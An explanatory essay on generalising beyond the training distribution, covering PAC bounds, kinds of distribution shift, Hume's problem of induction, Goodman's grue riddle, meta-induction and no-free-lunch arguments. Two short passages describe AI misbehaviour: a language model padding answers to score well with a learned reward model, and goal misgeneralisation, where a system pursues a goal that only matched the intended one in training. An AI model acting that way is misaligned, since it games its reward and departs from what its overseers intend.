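# Generalising from a limited training environment to unseen distributions

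## What does it mean to generalise to an environment never observed?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a learner to perform as intended on cases that come from a different source than the cases it learned from. For example, a diagnostic program trained on one hospital's scans may be used at another hospital, or a child who knows only the family's dog may meet a stranger's. The question of what justifies acting beyond a limited sample goes back to David Hume, and philosophers call it the problem of induction. Machine learning researchers have stated the question mathematically, and since the 1980s they have had a good answer for the easier case, in which the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

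*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a small example that introduces most of the vocabulary. Someone trains a neural network to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and it learns to do this extremely well. The top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. The network then receives a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The intended rule is "answer x". Another rule is "answer x XOR y", where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This rule outputs "dog" if the photo shows a dog or has a yellow top-left pixel, but not both.

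| Photo | Occurs in training | Answer under "dog" | Answer under "dog XOR yellow pixel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, red pixel | yes | cat | cat |
| dog, red pixel | yes | dog | dog |
| cat, yellow pixel | no | cat | dog |
| dog, yellow pixel | no | dog | cat |

The two rules give the same answer for every photo that could appear in training, but different answers for any photo with a yellow pixel. A neural network can represent either rule about equally easily. This is a modern version of a riddle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946.

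Each photo is an input, and its label is the correct answer for it. A distribution describes how likely each pair of input and label is. The network learns from data drawn from the training distribution, which in the example gives yellow pixels probability zero. When people use the finished network, its inputs come from the deployment distribution. An environment is a setting that generates data, such as one camera or one hospital, and each environment has its own distribution. Any difference between the training and deployment distributions is a distribution shift.

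"Dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel" are hypotheses, or candidate rules that map inputs to outputs. The set of rules from which the learner chooses is its hypothesis class. The choice is underdetermined when the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about unobserved cases. Training still leaves the network with one rule, and whatever leads it to that rule rather than another that fits the data equally well is its inductive bias. The bias may be an explicit preference for simple rules or a side effect of the network's design and training procedure. Aaronson and colleagues point out that even when the training distribution, deployment distribution, sample and hypothesis class are all fixed, generalisation to the yellow pixels can succeed or fail depending on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours by default.

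### The guarantee for an unchanged distribution

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines learning in a way that makes it possible to prove that a learner will succeed. The learner can request examples of a concept, which are drawn from a distribution D fixed by nature. It succeeds if, with high probability, it produces a rule that misses only a small share of the concept's instances, weighted by their probability under D. The rule may therefore be wrong about any number of conceivable cases, as long as their total probability under D is small.

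Suppose that an urn holds a very large number of marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions, and that someone wants a sample whose types account for all but 1 per cent of the urn. Valiant derives a bound showing that about 2,920 draws are enough to achieve this with more than 99 per cent confidence, whatever the proportions. The sample may miss some rare types. This matters little if future marbles come from the same urn, but a second urn might contain only the missing types.

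In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, extended Valiant's model and included a short proof for finite hypothesis classes. Let |H| be the number of hypotheses in the class H, let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate, and let δ be the tolerable probability that the learner ends up with a worse rule than that. Assume that the correct rule is somewhere in H, and that the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all m of its examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen hypothesis has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

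m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The proof starts with one bad hypothesis, meaning one whose error rate is greater than ε. It is wrong on a single random example with probability greater than ε, so it is right with probability less than 1 − ε. It is right on all m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them is right on all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

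With 20 binary digits, one can write down a class of 2^20 hypotheses, about a million. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the natural logarithm of 2^20 is 13.86 and that of 1/δ is 4.61. Their sum divided by ε gives about 1,850 photos. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 70 more, because the number of photos grows with the logarithm of the class size.

Often, no available rule is perfect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the corresponding bound for this case. It ensures that the error rate on the sample is within ε of the true error rate for every hypothesis at once, and with the same numbers, it requires about 95,800 photos. For infinite classes, Blumer and colleagues use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead of the number of hypotheses. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses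 can label in every possible way. These variants change the number of examples needed, but all keep the same assumption about where the examples come from.

The proof uses that assumption in the sentence "a single random example exposes it with probability greater than ε". A hypothesis's error rate is the probability that it gets a future case wrong, and its chance of exposure is the probability that it gets a training case wrong. The two are equal because Blumer and colleagues draw the training examples from one distribution P and define error as the probability of a wrong answer under the same P. They are no longer equal for the rule "dog XOR yellow pixel" when every deployment photo has a yellow pixel. The rule's error rate at deployment is 1, but the probability that a training photo exposes it is 0, so it is certain to survive all 1,850 training photos and would survive any larger number.

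Learning theorists call such bounds "distribution-free" because they hold for every distribution P, so nobody needs to know what P is. The bounds still require P to stay the same between training and use. Geisa, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*, observe that earlier definitions of learning often assumed this implicitly. Their definition of a learning task has one distribution for the training data and another for evaluation, and it requires no relation between them. They add that the two must be related if anyone is to solve the problem.

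Aaronson and colleagues chose this example because no one seriously expects a practical system to fail when a pixel changes colour. They object that the classical theorems cannot explain why such systems succeed.

### What can change between training and deployment

Shifts are usually classified by what stays the same. Zhao uses the term covariate shift when the inputs change in frequency but the relation between input and label does not. A classifier trained on summer photos and used in winter will be given far more photos with snow, but a dog in snow is still a dog. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the photos of each animal look as they did before. This happens when a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs is used at a boarding kennel where nine animals in ten are dogs. Under concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so a rule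 that was right in training can be wrong at deployment. For instance, the same photo of a wolf needs a different label if the users decide to count wolves as dogs.

The yellow pixel is a covariate shift. The intended rule remains correct, and any error comes from the hypothesis the learner happened to choose. Zhao cautions that these names are diagnostic and guarantee nothing, so calling a shift "covariate" helps only if the relation between input and label is stable, which someone has to check.

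A spurious feature is one that predicts the answer in training but not in every environment of interest. In a toy model that Zhao describes, one core feature determines the label in every environment, and a second feature agrees with the label with a probability that varies between environments. If that probability is 0.95 in training and 0.05 at deployment, a rule that relies only on the second feature is wrong 5 per cent of the time in training and 95 per cent of the time at deployment. The red pixel, by contrast, is constant in training and so predicts nothing there, but a learner can still end up with a rule that depends on it.

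Any of these kinds of shift may either mix familiar cases in new proportions or introduce cases that had probability zero in training. This distinction matters more for what a learner can achieve. An example from Blumer and colleagues illustrates the first, milder case. A learner has to acquire the concept of a man of "medium build", which covers weights from 150 to 185 pounds and heights from 5'4" to 6'0". It sees randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the smallest rectangle of weights and heights that contains all the positive examples. With ε and δ at 0.01, about 2,400 men are enough. The learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so all its mistakes fall in a rim just within the true boundary. In a wrestling club whose members nearly all weigh 184 pounds, that rim may hold most of the people, and the error rate may be far above 1 per cent. But if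 such men also turned up occasionally in training, a larger sample would have pushed the learned boundary outwards, so the problem is still soluble with more examples.

Cases of probability zero are different, as a short argument from Zhao shows. Let A be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur at deployment. Suppose two worlds have the same correct labels outside A and opposite labels inside it. Training is identical in both, so the learner has the same grounds for choosing a rule. Any answer the rule gives on an input in A is wrong in one of the two worlds. If A makes up 30 per cent of deployment cases, the rule errs on at least 15 per cent of all deployment cases in at least one world. Ruling out either world requires an assumption about how the labels inside A relate to those outside.

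An input the learner has never seen may still have had a nonzero probability of appearing in training. Practically every photo that a classifier meets in use is new to it, pixel for pixel, and the classical guarantee covers such photos as long as they could have turned up in training. The learner cannot always tell from its sample whether a kind of photo has probability zero or is only rare. If one training photo in 10,000 had a yellow pixel, a sample of 1,850 photos would still contain no yellow pixel about 83 per cent of the time.

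A claim that a system generalises to unobserved environments is incomplete until someone says which environments. Zhao defines the quantity to control as the worst error rate over a stated set of deployment environments. The task is impossible if that set includes environments with arbitrary labels, but a set that is too narrow may leave out the shift that occurs. Geisa and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on whether a learner should have to handle any possible new task or only a specified one.

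### Environments for systems that act

A classifier's answers do not affect which photo comes next. An agent is a system whose outputs are actions, which help determine what it observes afterwards. The cat-and-dog classifier becomes a simple agent if it controls a pet door meant to admit only dogs. If it lets in a cat by mistake, the next photos may show a cat in the kitchen. An agent's environment is whatever responds to its actions, supplying the next observation and, in many training schemes, a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The situations the agent meets depend on both the environment and the policy, so a change in policy can cause a distribution shift even if the environment stays the same.

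Language models trained on human preferences are one example. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and further training adjusts the language model's policy so that its responses score well. The compared responses come from an earlier policy. As Zhao explains, the adjusted policy produces a different distribution of responses, and the reward model may have to score kinds of response that were rare in its data. Suppose that people often preferred detailed answers because the short ones left out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and the language model may then produce needlessly long answers that score well but help the user less. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the earlier policy, which limits this shift but does not remove it.

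AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Alignment depends on how systems behave outside training, because developers can correct only the behaviour they observe, and the consequences that matter come mostly from deployment. Suppose one system has the intended goal and another has a goal that merely coincides with it throughout training. Both will receive the same feedback, just as the two rules about dogs get the same score on red-pixel photos. If the second system then competently pursues its own goal in a new environment, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Worries about the dangers of more powerful AI are among the reasons Aaronson and colleagues give for returning to Hume's question.

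In the cats and dogs example, anyone who notices the red pixel can add photos with yellow pixels. For a large system, nobody has a list of all the features that stayed constant during training, and at least one of them can't be fixed by adding data. If a system stops learning before people begin to use it, all its training examples predate every case it will handle.

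## Can any inference from observed to unobserved cases be justified?

Developers who deploy a trained system have to reason from observed cases to unobserved ones. People do the same when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did. David Hume asked what reasoning supports that expectation, first in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and more briefly in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He accepted that everyone reasons this way and that it usually works, but he could find no argument leading from the earlier loaves to the next one and concluded that none exists.

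### Hume's dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the argument as a series of premises, so that a critic can see which one to reject. In shortened form, it runs as follows:

1. The step from "all observed bread has nourished" to "the next loaf will nourish" presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Commentators call this assumption the Uniformity Principle.
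2. An argument for the principle must either be demonstrative, which means that it relies on pure reasoning, or draw on experience.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous. So no demonstrative argument establishes the principle.
4. An argument from experience moves from observed cases to unobserved ones. It therefore presupposes the principle and is circular.
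5. So no argument supports the principle. If the inference to the next loaf needs such an argument, it is unjustified.

Pure reasoning cannot prove that the next loaf of bread will nourish us as past loaves did, and an appeal to experience assumes what it is meant to prove, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The no-free-lunch theorems restate the point about pure reasoning for learning algorithms, since for any algorithm there are logically possible worlds in which it does badly.

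The guarantee that Blumer and colleagues proved does not escape the dilemma. The argument is demonstrative, but it holds only if the distribution stays the same, which is a precise version of the Uniformity Principle. Anyone who wants to assert the guarantee unconditionally needs evidence that the distribution will stay the same, and all such evidence comes from the past.

Hume may have asked for too much, and it may be enough to argue that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out such an argument for an urn of white and black balls in unknown proportions. If w of the first N draws were white, the probability that the next ball is white is (w + 1)/(N + 2). This is 0.89 after 90 white balls in 100 draws, and 0.99 after 100 in 100. The calculation is pure mathematics, but it assumes that every draw comes from the same urn and that all proportions were equally likely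 beforehand. Bruno de Finetti later showed that, for an endless series of draws, exchangeability can replace the first assumption. Exchangeability means that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. Assuming this of past and future draws together is an explicit way of again assuming that the future resembles the past, and the mathematics does not justify it.

In 1947 Donald Williams tried to justify inferences from samples without making assumptions about the population. As a matter of arithmetic, most large samples from any population have nearly the same proportions as the whole, so he argued that someone who holds a large sample may conclude that it probably matches its population. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, defends the step from "most" to "probably" with the example of a stranger's cat. Most cats like a scratch behind the ears, so it is reasonable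 to scratch this one without checking that it was randomly selected, unless you learn that the neighbourhood is full of disturbed cats. Ian Hacking and Patrick Maher have objected to a different step. Even if a sampling method produces matching samples most of the time, it may not be probable that a particular sample matches, given what it contains. A new environment adds another difficulty, because someone who takes a diagnostic program to a second hospital knows that none of the sample came from there, and so has some reason not to treat the new patients as random members of the sampled population.

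Other philosophers accept a circular argument for induction. They argue that inductive inferences have mostly succeeded, so they will mostly succeed in future. This argument does not include its conclusion among its premises, but it does use the rule it defends. James Van Cleve and David Papineau think this is harmless, because a reliable rule can give someone a justified belief even if that person has not first shown the rule to be reliable. Wesley Salmon had pointed out, however, that the same kind of argument can support a perverse rule, counterinduction, which predicts that whatever has mostly happened will stop happening. Counterinduction has mostly failed, so applying the rule to its own record predicts that it will now succeed. Papineau concedes that the argument for induction cannot persuade a sceptic and treats it as a check that our beliefs are consistent.

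Hume's explanation was that custom, or habit, leads people to expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because past loaves did. In machine learning terms, he was describing the human inductive bias. This explains why people form the expectation but doesn't justify it.

### Goodman's riddle

Nelson Goodman thought that nobody could meet Hume's demand or needed to. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) explains that Goodman compared induction with deduction. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and usually nobody asks for more. Likewise, an inductive inference would be justified if it followed the rules of good inductive practice. The remaining task would be to write down those rules.

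The obvious candidate is "if all observed Fs have been G, expect other Fs to be G". Goodman's riddle shows that it cannot be right as it stands. Suppose that every emerald examined before a certain time t is green. Goodman introduces the predicate "grue", which "applies to all things examined before t just in case they are green", and to anything else just in case it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. The rule therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t. No stone has to change colour. An emerald that is still in the ground at time t is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue all along. (Roberts notes that emeralds are green by definition, but the example has stuck.)

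Goodman calls a predicate projectible if its observed instances support claims about unobserved ones. The riddle is to explain why "green" seems to be projectible and "grue" does not. Many people first reply that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered with a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green.

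| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing | grue | bleen |
| Blue thing | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to mention a time to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so to them "green" would be the artificial word. Broadview Press' *Sceptical Doubts and Puzzles* (2011) concludes that how people talk seems partly to determine which generalisations they take their experience to support.

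Rudolf Carnap proposed banning predicates that refer to a time or place. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, argue that a ban would exclude too much and too little. It would exclude "born in France", although a random sample is a good way to estimate how many members of a group were born there. It would also allow predicates built from exact descriptions of the things in the sample plus an arbitrary extra property. The rule "dog XOR yellow pixel" would also escape the ban, because it works like "grue", with the red pixel in place of "examined before t", but refers to no time or place.

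Goodman's own answer was to prefer the hypothesis with the better-entrenched predicate when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about new cases. A predicate is better entrenched if people have used it more often in past predictions, whether or not those predictions succeeded. People have long made predictions using "green" but have hardly ever made them using "grue". Goodman thought that entrenchment makes a way of sorting things the right one. He did not claim that entrenched predicates succeed because they match divisions in nature.

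This describes which predictions people accept, but it is less clear that it gives them a reason to do so. By the same standard, a community that had always spoken of grue would be right to expect blue emeralds after t. Either that community or ours will be surprised, and we cannot tell which from the two histories of word use. Background knowledge can also override entrenchment. A dissertation titled *Goodman's Paradox* constructs cases in which it is reasonable to project "grue" rather than "green". If a customs office opens all its crates of green stones before t and all its crates of blue stones afterwards, an inspector who knows this should expect the stones to be grue.

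Thorn and Schurz ask instead when projecting a predicate is reliable. They describe ideal conditions for induction, in which every possible sample of a given size is equally likely and the intrinsic properties of things do not depend on which things are sampled. Suppose there are 1,000 green stones, and someone examines a random 100 before t and the rest later. The 100 stones in the sample are all both green and grue. All 1,000 stones are green, but only the 100 examined before t, or 10 per cent, are grue. This is true whichever 100 stones are picked, so the sample reliably indicates the proportion of stones that are green but not the proportion that are grue. This argument favours "green" without appealing to the history of language.

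However, both conditions are assumptions about how the sample arose. The training photos of cats and dogs might all come from one camera, while a second camera gives every photo a yellow top-left pixel. No photo from the second camera had any chance of entering the sample, so the random sampling condition fails for the two cameras taken together.

### Local facts instead of a universal principle

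The future resembles the past only in some respects. Having been under 40 on every birthday so far gives someone no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha and John Norton conclude that inductive inferences do not all rely on a single Uniformity Principle. On this view, Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference presupposes something about the world, which may be true, with the claim that they all presuppose the same thing. The second claim does not follow from the first, just as it does not follow from every child having a mother that all children have the same mother. If each inference has its own presupposition, a different inference can support that presupposition without circularity.

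Norton (2014), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, gives the example of chemists who find that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C and infer that all samples do. The inference is warranted by the chemical fact that samples of a single element generally share such physical properties. There are exceptions, because some elements exist in several forms with different melting points, so the inference is risky and not a deduction. Another inference of the same form may have no warrant. If a few candles melt at 60 °C, one cannot conclude that all candles do, because manufacturers use different waxes. Norton calls this the material theory of induction. According to this theory, there are no universal rules of induction, so no one has to justify them.

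But the warranting fact also needs support. Chemists believe that elements are uniform because all samples of an element consist of atoms of the same type, arranged in mostly the same way. They believe this because of further experiments, and interpreting those experiments relies on further facts. Sober rejects the universal principle but still reaches Hume's sceptical conclusion. In his view, an observation supports a hypothesis only relative to a background theory, and however far back one traces the support, observations never suffice by themselves. Norton once suggested that some chains of justification may end in brute facts of experience. Okasha replied that if brute facts alone can support an inference, it is hard to see why inductions needed warranting facts. Okasha does allow that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle.

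Norton replies that support in a mature science runs in many directions, whereas his critics imagine knowledge as a stack of layers, with bare experience at the bottom and each layer resting only on those below it. Researchers may adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to warrant an inference, and find evidence for it later. The results support one another like the stones of an arch. Someone who doubts evolution, for example, must eventually also doubt accepted results in geology, the radiochemistry used to date rocks, and the time scales of cosmology. Norton takes this interdependence as a sign of how solid science is and denies that it is a fatal circularity. Even if his theory fails to stop the regress, he writes, it "fares no worse than all the other accounts".

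The arch explains how scientists can make well-supported inferences without starting from nothing. It is less convincing as an answer to Hume. All the observations that support the arch come from times and places that people have sampled, and two tightly connected bodies of belief could agree about those times and places but disagree about all others. Peter Achinstein, Thomas Kelly and John Worrall have also questioned whether the theory can do without general rules. Okasha's example of induction without rules was Bayesian updating, in which people revise their probabilities as evidence arrives, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone who updates this way follows a common rule.

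On the material theory, extending a rule from the first camera's photos to the second's requires a fact that connects the two. Developers know that a camera does not change the species of the animal in front of it, and this warrants expecting "dog" to be the right rule for the new photos. But they learned this from experience with other cameras, not from the training photos. In other cases, nobody may know a suitable fact. If a disease might look different in a population that no one has scanned, the theory does not justify extending a diagnostic rule to it.

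### Induction as the best available method

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and sought a weaker justification for induction. A doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient still has a reason to operate if she knows that nothing else could. In 1938 Reichenbach made a similar case for estimating the long-run frequency of an event by its observed frequency, so that m occurrences in n observations give an estimate of m/n. Every method fails if the event has no stable long-run frequency, but if it has one, m/n will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay that close.

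Many other rules have the same property, such as estimating a frequency of zero until the millionth observation and m/n from then on. Reichenbach preferred his rule for its simplicity, but the guarantee gives no reason to trust any estimate at any particular time. He compared the person who reasons inductively to a fisherman in unexplored waters, who may as well cast his net because otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Marc Lange has objected that this assumes casting the net has no downside. Hospitals cannot assume this when they try out a diagnostic program on unfamiliar patients.

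Reichenbach argued that even if a soothsayer predicted better than any scientist, people would still need induction to discover this from the soothsayer's record. Gerhard Schurz developed the idea into meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of prediction methods. In each round, every available method makes a prediction between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of these, giving more weight to the methods that have done better so far. Once the outcome is known, each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1. Regret is the amount by which the meta-inductivist's average loss exceeds that of the best method.

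The bound on regret comes from the mathematics of prediction with expert advice, and the proof is short. Let there be N methods and T rounds. Give each method the weight e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is a positive number that sets how fast the weights respond. The sum of the weights starts at N. At the end, it is at least e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best method, because that method's weight is part of the sum. If the meta-inductivist has a loss of ℓ in some round, a standard inequality shows that the sum is multiplied by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8), provided that the measure of loss is convex, as the distance between prediction and truth is. After T rounds with a total loss of M, the sum is therefore at most N·e^(−ηM + η²T/8). Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives

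M − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T). Dividing by T then gives a regret per round of at most

√(ln N / 2T).

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, ln N is 2.303, and the bound is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. The meta-inductivist's total loss is therefore at most 34 more than the best method's, out of a possible 1,000. This choice of η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky give a version without this requirement, in which the meta-inductivist adjusts η along the way. Its bound is 1.78·√(ln N / T), or about 0.085 for the same numbers. Both bounds hold however the events are produced, even if an adversary chooses them.

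Schurz then argues that it is reasonable to favour ordinary induction now, because meta-induction is optimal among the available methods and ordinary induction has so far had a better record than its rivals. He argues that this is not circular, since the case for meta-induction is purely mathematical. Tom Sterkenburg objects that this gives ordinary induction very little support. At most, the argument supports using it for the next prediction, and only if its record is so much better that the weighted average nearly coincides with its prediction. If another method did better from tomorrow, the meta-inductivist would start to follow that one.

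In the proof, the weights change only after the correct answer is revealed. A single prediction in a new environment, with no feedback, gets no useful guarantee. For 10 methods and one round, the first bound is √(2.303/2), or about 1.07, but the loss can never exceed 1 anyway. Good results in other environments do not help. Suppose that a meta-inductivist has classified 1,000 photos from the first camera, learning the right answer after each, and then receives one photo from the second. A complete miss on that photo raises the average loss by at most about 0.001, so the bound on the average can easily hold while the only prediction about the new environment is wrong.

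In the case of cats and dogs, suppose the available methods are "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel". Both have perfect records on the first camera, so their weights are equal. On the first photo from the second camera, one predicts 1 and the other 0, so the meta-inductivist predicts 0.5. If feedback continues, the XOR rule loses weight. With η set for two methods and 1,000 rounds, its weight falls below 1 per cent of the total after 62 labelled photos from the second camera.

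Spelda and Stritecky apply the optimality defence to machine learning, where people usually deploy a model because it has a low error rate on held-out test data. They point out that deployment also relies on a human inductive inference that the conditions of use will resemble the test data. They think nobody can show such inferences to be reliable without circular reasoning, and that the most one can claim is that a method is optimal given the available records of success and failure. They therefore encourage researchers to publish how their models perform, including in deployment.

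This defence becomes weaker when the records stop tracking the truth, which Spelda and Stritecky show can happen in several ways. In some applications, nobody can check the answer. Astronomers use machine learning to reconstruct images of distant objects from sparse radio-telescope data, and climate scientists use it to reconstruct past climates from traces in ice cores and tree rings. They have to judge their methods on simulated data or present-day examples, which assumes that these resemble the distant case. In other applications, an adversary keeps changing the data, so a method's record covers only past attacks, and using it against future ones requires assumptions about the adversary. Feedback may also arrive late, and the meta-inductivist's short-run regret may be higher in the meantime. Spelda and Stritecky stress that meta-induction is still optimal in the long run despite these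 problems. But if researchers never learn the truth, they have no scores to which they can apply the theorem, and a method that is optimal relative to present records can still be wrong about the distant object.

### Convergence and changes of mind

Formal learning theory also does not try to show that a prediction is likely to be true. It compares methods by whether they eventually settle on the right answer, whatever the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) introduces it with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another and wants to know whether all of them are black. After the first black raven, a bold method conjectures that all ravens are black, and it corrects itself if a raven of another colour appears. If all observed ravens are black, the method is right from the first one on. A sceptical method concludes only what the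 evidence entails, so if every raven is in fact black, it never answers the question. The bold method is therefore better for someone who wants to reach the right answer, even though its next prediction may be false and the ornithologist can never be certain of having finished.

The same approach gives a reason to project "green". Each time t defines a different version of "grue". Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some particular t. Until a blue emerald appears, the natural rule is to conjecture that all emeralds are green. The time of the first blue emerald then reveals t, and the rule settles on the right version of grue. A "gruesome" rule is to always conjecture that emeralds will be blue from the next one onwards. If all emeralds are green, this rule is wrong at every stage and never converges.

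Some less extreme rules do converge. For example, a rule might start by predicting that emeralds will be blue from the hundredth onwards, then switch to "all green" if the hundredth is green. To exclude such rules, learning theorists also count changes of mind. The natural rule switches at most once, at the first blue emerald. The alternative may have to switch twice, first to "all green" if the hundredth emerald is green, and again if the two-hundredth is blue. The same argument applies to any convergent rule that at some stage projects a version of "grue". If green emeralds keep coming, the rule must eventually switch to "all green", and the next emerald may then be blue, which forces another switch.

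Speakers of the grue-bleen language would reach the same verdict in their own terms, so this argument does not treat "grue" as an inferior word. But the argument depends on which possibilities are open. Oliver Schulte and David Chart have described other sets of possibilities for which the same standards favour projecting "grue" from a sample of green emeralds. Anyone using the theory therefore needs a prior view of what is possible, though not of how probable each possibility is.

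A learner using the natural rule discovers that the emeralds are grue only by wrongly predicting the colour of the first blue one. With the second camera, a learner that starts with "dog" and switches after a wrong answer will settle on the correct one of the two rules, provided someone labels the new photos correctly. A classifier that no longer learns cannot make the one change of mind that the theory allows. The theory also gives no guarantee about a new environment that nobody ever observes. In the raven example, the goal is to be right about the observed ravens, so a white raven that nobody ever sees does not count against the bold method.

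### Doing without induction

Karl Popper accepted that Hume's argument was unanswerable but denied that science needs induction. In his account, scientists propose bold hypotheses and try to refute them. If a hypothesis entails that the next swan is white, and the swan is black, the hypothesis is false. This inference is deductive. Popper held that scientists learn by eliminating errors and never have to infer that a hypothesis is true or probable.

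Refutation is a poor guide for some questions. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite set of observations can refute either hypothesis, since any swans observed so far might be exceptions. An ornithologist who starts with the wrong hypothesis and waits for a refutation will keep it forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on learning theory gives a better method, which is to switch hypotheses whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans observed so far have the colour that the current hypothesis treats as exceptional. Because there are only finitely many exceptions, this method eventually settles on the correct hypothesis.

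Salmon objected more generally that people need to act on hypotheses that nobody has yet refuted, and that such hypotheses can contradict one another. The photos from the first camera refute neither "dog" nor "dog XOR yellow pixel", so the two rules are equal by Popper's deductive standard, but a developer who has to install a classifier behind the second camera must choose one of them. If there is time, the developer can follow Popper's method by looking for a photo on which the rules disagree and checking the answer. Without such a test, Popper could only appeal to what he called corroboration, a measure of how well a hypothesis has stood up to tests so far. But a developer who relies on corroboration to predict how well a rule will work behind a new camera is making an inductive inference.

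## Can a learner work without assumptions, and is simplicity a good one?

A learning algorithm needs assumptions beyond the data to choose between "dog" and "dog XOR yellow pixel". The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that if all rules are equally plausible beforehand, the data give no reason to prefer one answer about an unseen case over another. The best-known candidate for such an assumption is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses.

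### The counting argument

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the theorem that needs only counting. Suppose an unknown function f assigns to each whole number from 0 to 18 another number in the same range. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0). A function that fits these observations can take any of 19 values at each of the 16 remaining inputs, so 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Fixing f(0) = 0 leaves 15 inputs free, so 19^15 of these functions give that answer. The same number give each other possible answer, so the functions that fit are spread evenly over all 19.

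In general, if there are n inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner has observed m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) functions fit the data. At any unseen input, each possible output comes from k^(n−m−1) of them. However the learner uses the data to make its predictions for the 16 unseen inputs, exactly one of the fitting functions makes all 16 right, and about 42 per cent make all 16 wrong.

Most people would guess that f(x) = x and predict 0. But another function also fits:

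f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. At x = 0 it is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9, so this cubic predicts 9. The two functions disagree on all 16 unseen inputs.

Classical learning theory favours small hypothesis classes, but this is not a reason to prefer f(x) = x to the cubic. The function f(x) = x belongs to the class of linear functions, which has 361 members, while the class of all polynomials up to the third degree has 130,321. But the cubic also belongs to a class of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The bound that Blumer and colleagues proved depends only on the size of the class, so it is the same for both classes of 361. It also assumes that the correct function is in the class, which is the point in dispute.

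Ebtekar and colleagues constructed the second class after seeing the data, which might seem like a trick. But they ask why this class looks tailored to the data when the linear class does not. Without a prior preference for linear functions, the two cases are symmetric. Low degree is not a safe guide in general either. A function that gives 0 for every input below 10 and 10 for every other input is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

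Testing on held-out data does not remove the difficulty. A statistician could randomly pick a function that fits the observations, test it on held-out ones, and repeat this until a function passes. That function is still a random choice among those that fit both sets of observations, so its values at the remaining inputs are as arbitrary as before.

### Learning from past problems

People usually defend a preference for linear functions by saying that it has worked before. Using earlier problems to learn how to approach new ones is called meta-learning, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to it too. If we number the 19^19 functions from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs, a series of problems is itself a function that maps each position in the series to the number of the correct solution. A learner that has solved 1,000 problems has observed this larger function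 at 1,000 inputs, and the next problem is an unseen input. Even if the solution was f(x) = x every time, all 19^19 solutions to the next problem are still possible, and each occurs in the same number of possible continuations of the series.

The same is true of biases supplied by evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day the creatures face one input, and only those whose function returns it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those three correctly. But if every function was equally common at the start, only 1 in 19 of them survives a new input on the fourth day, the same share as on the first. The share is larger if functions like f(x) = x were more common at the start. So selection can build on an initial bias but cannot produce the first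 one.

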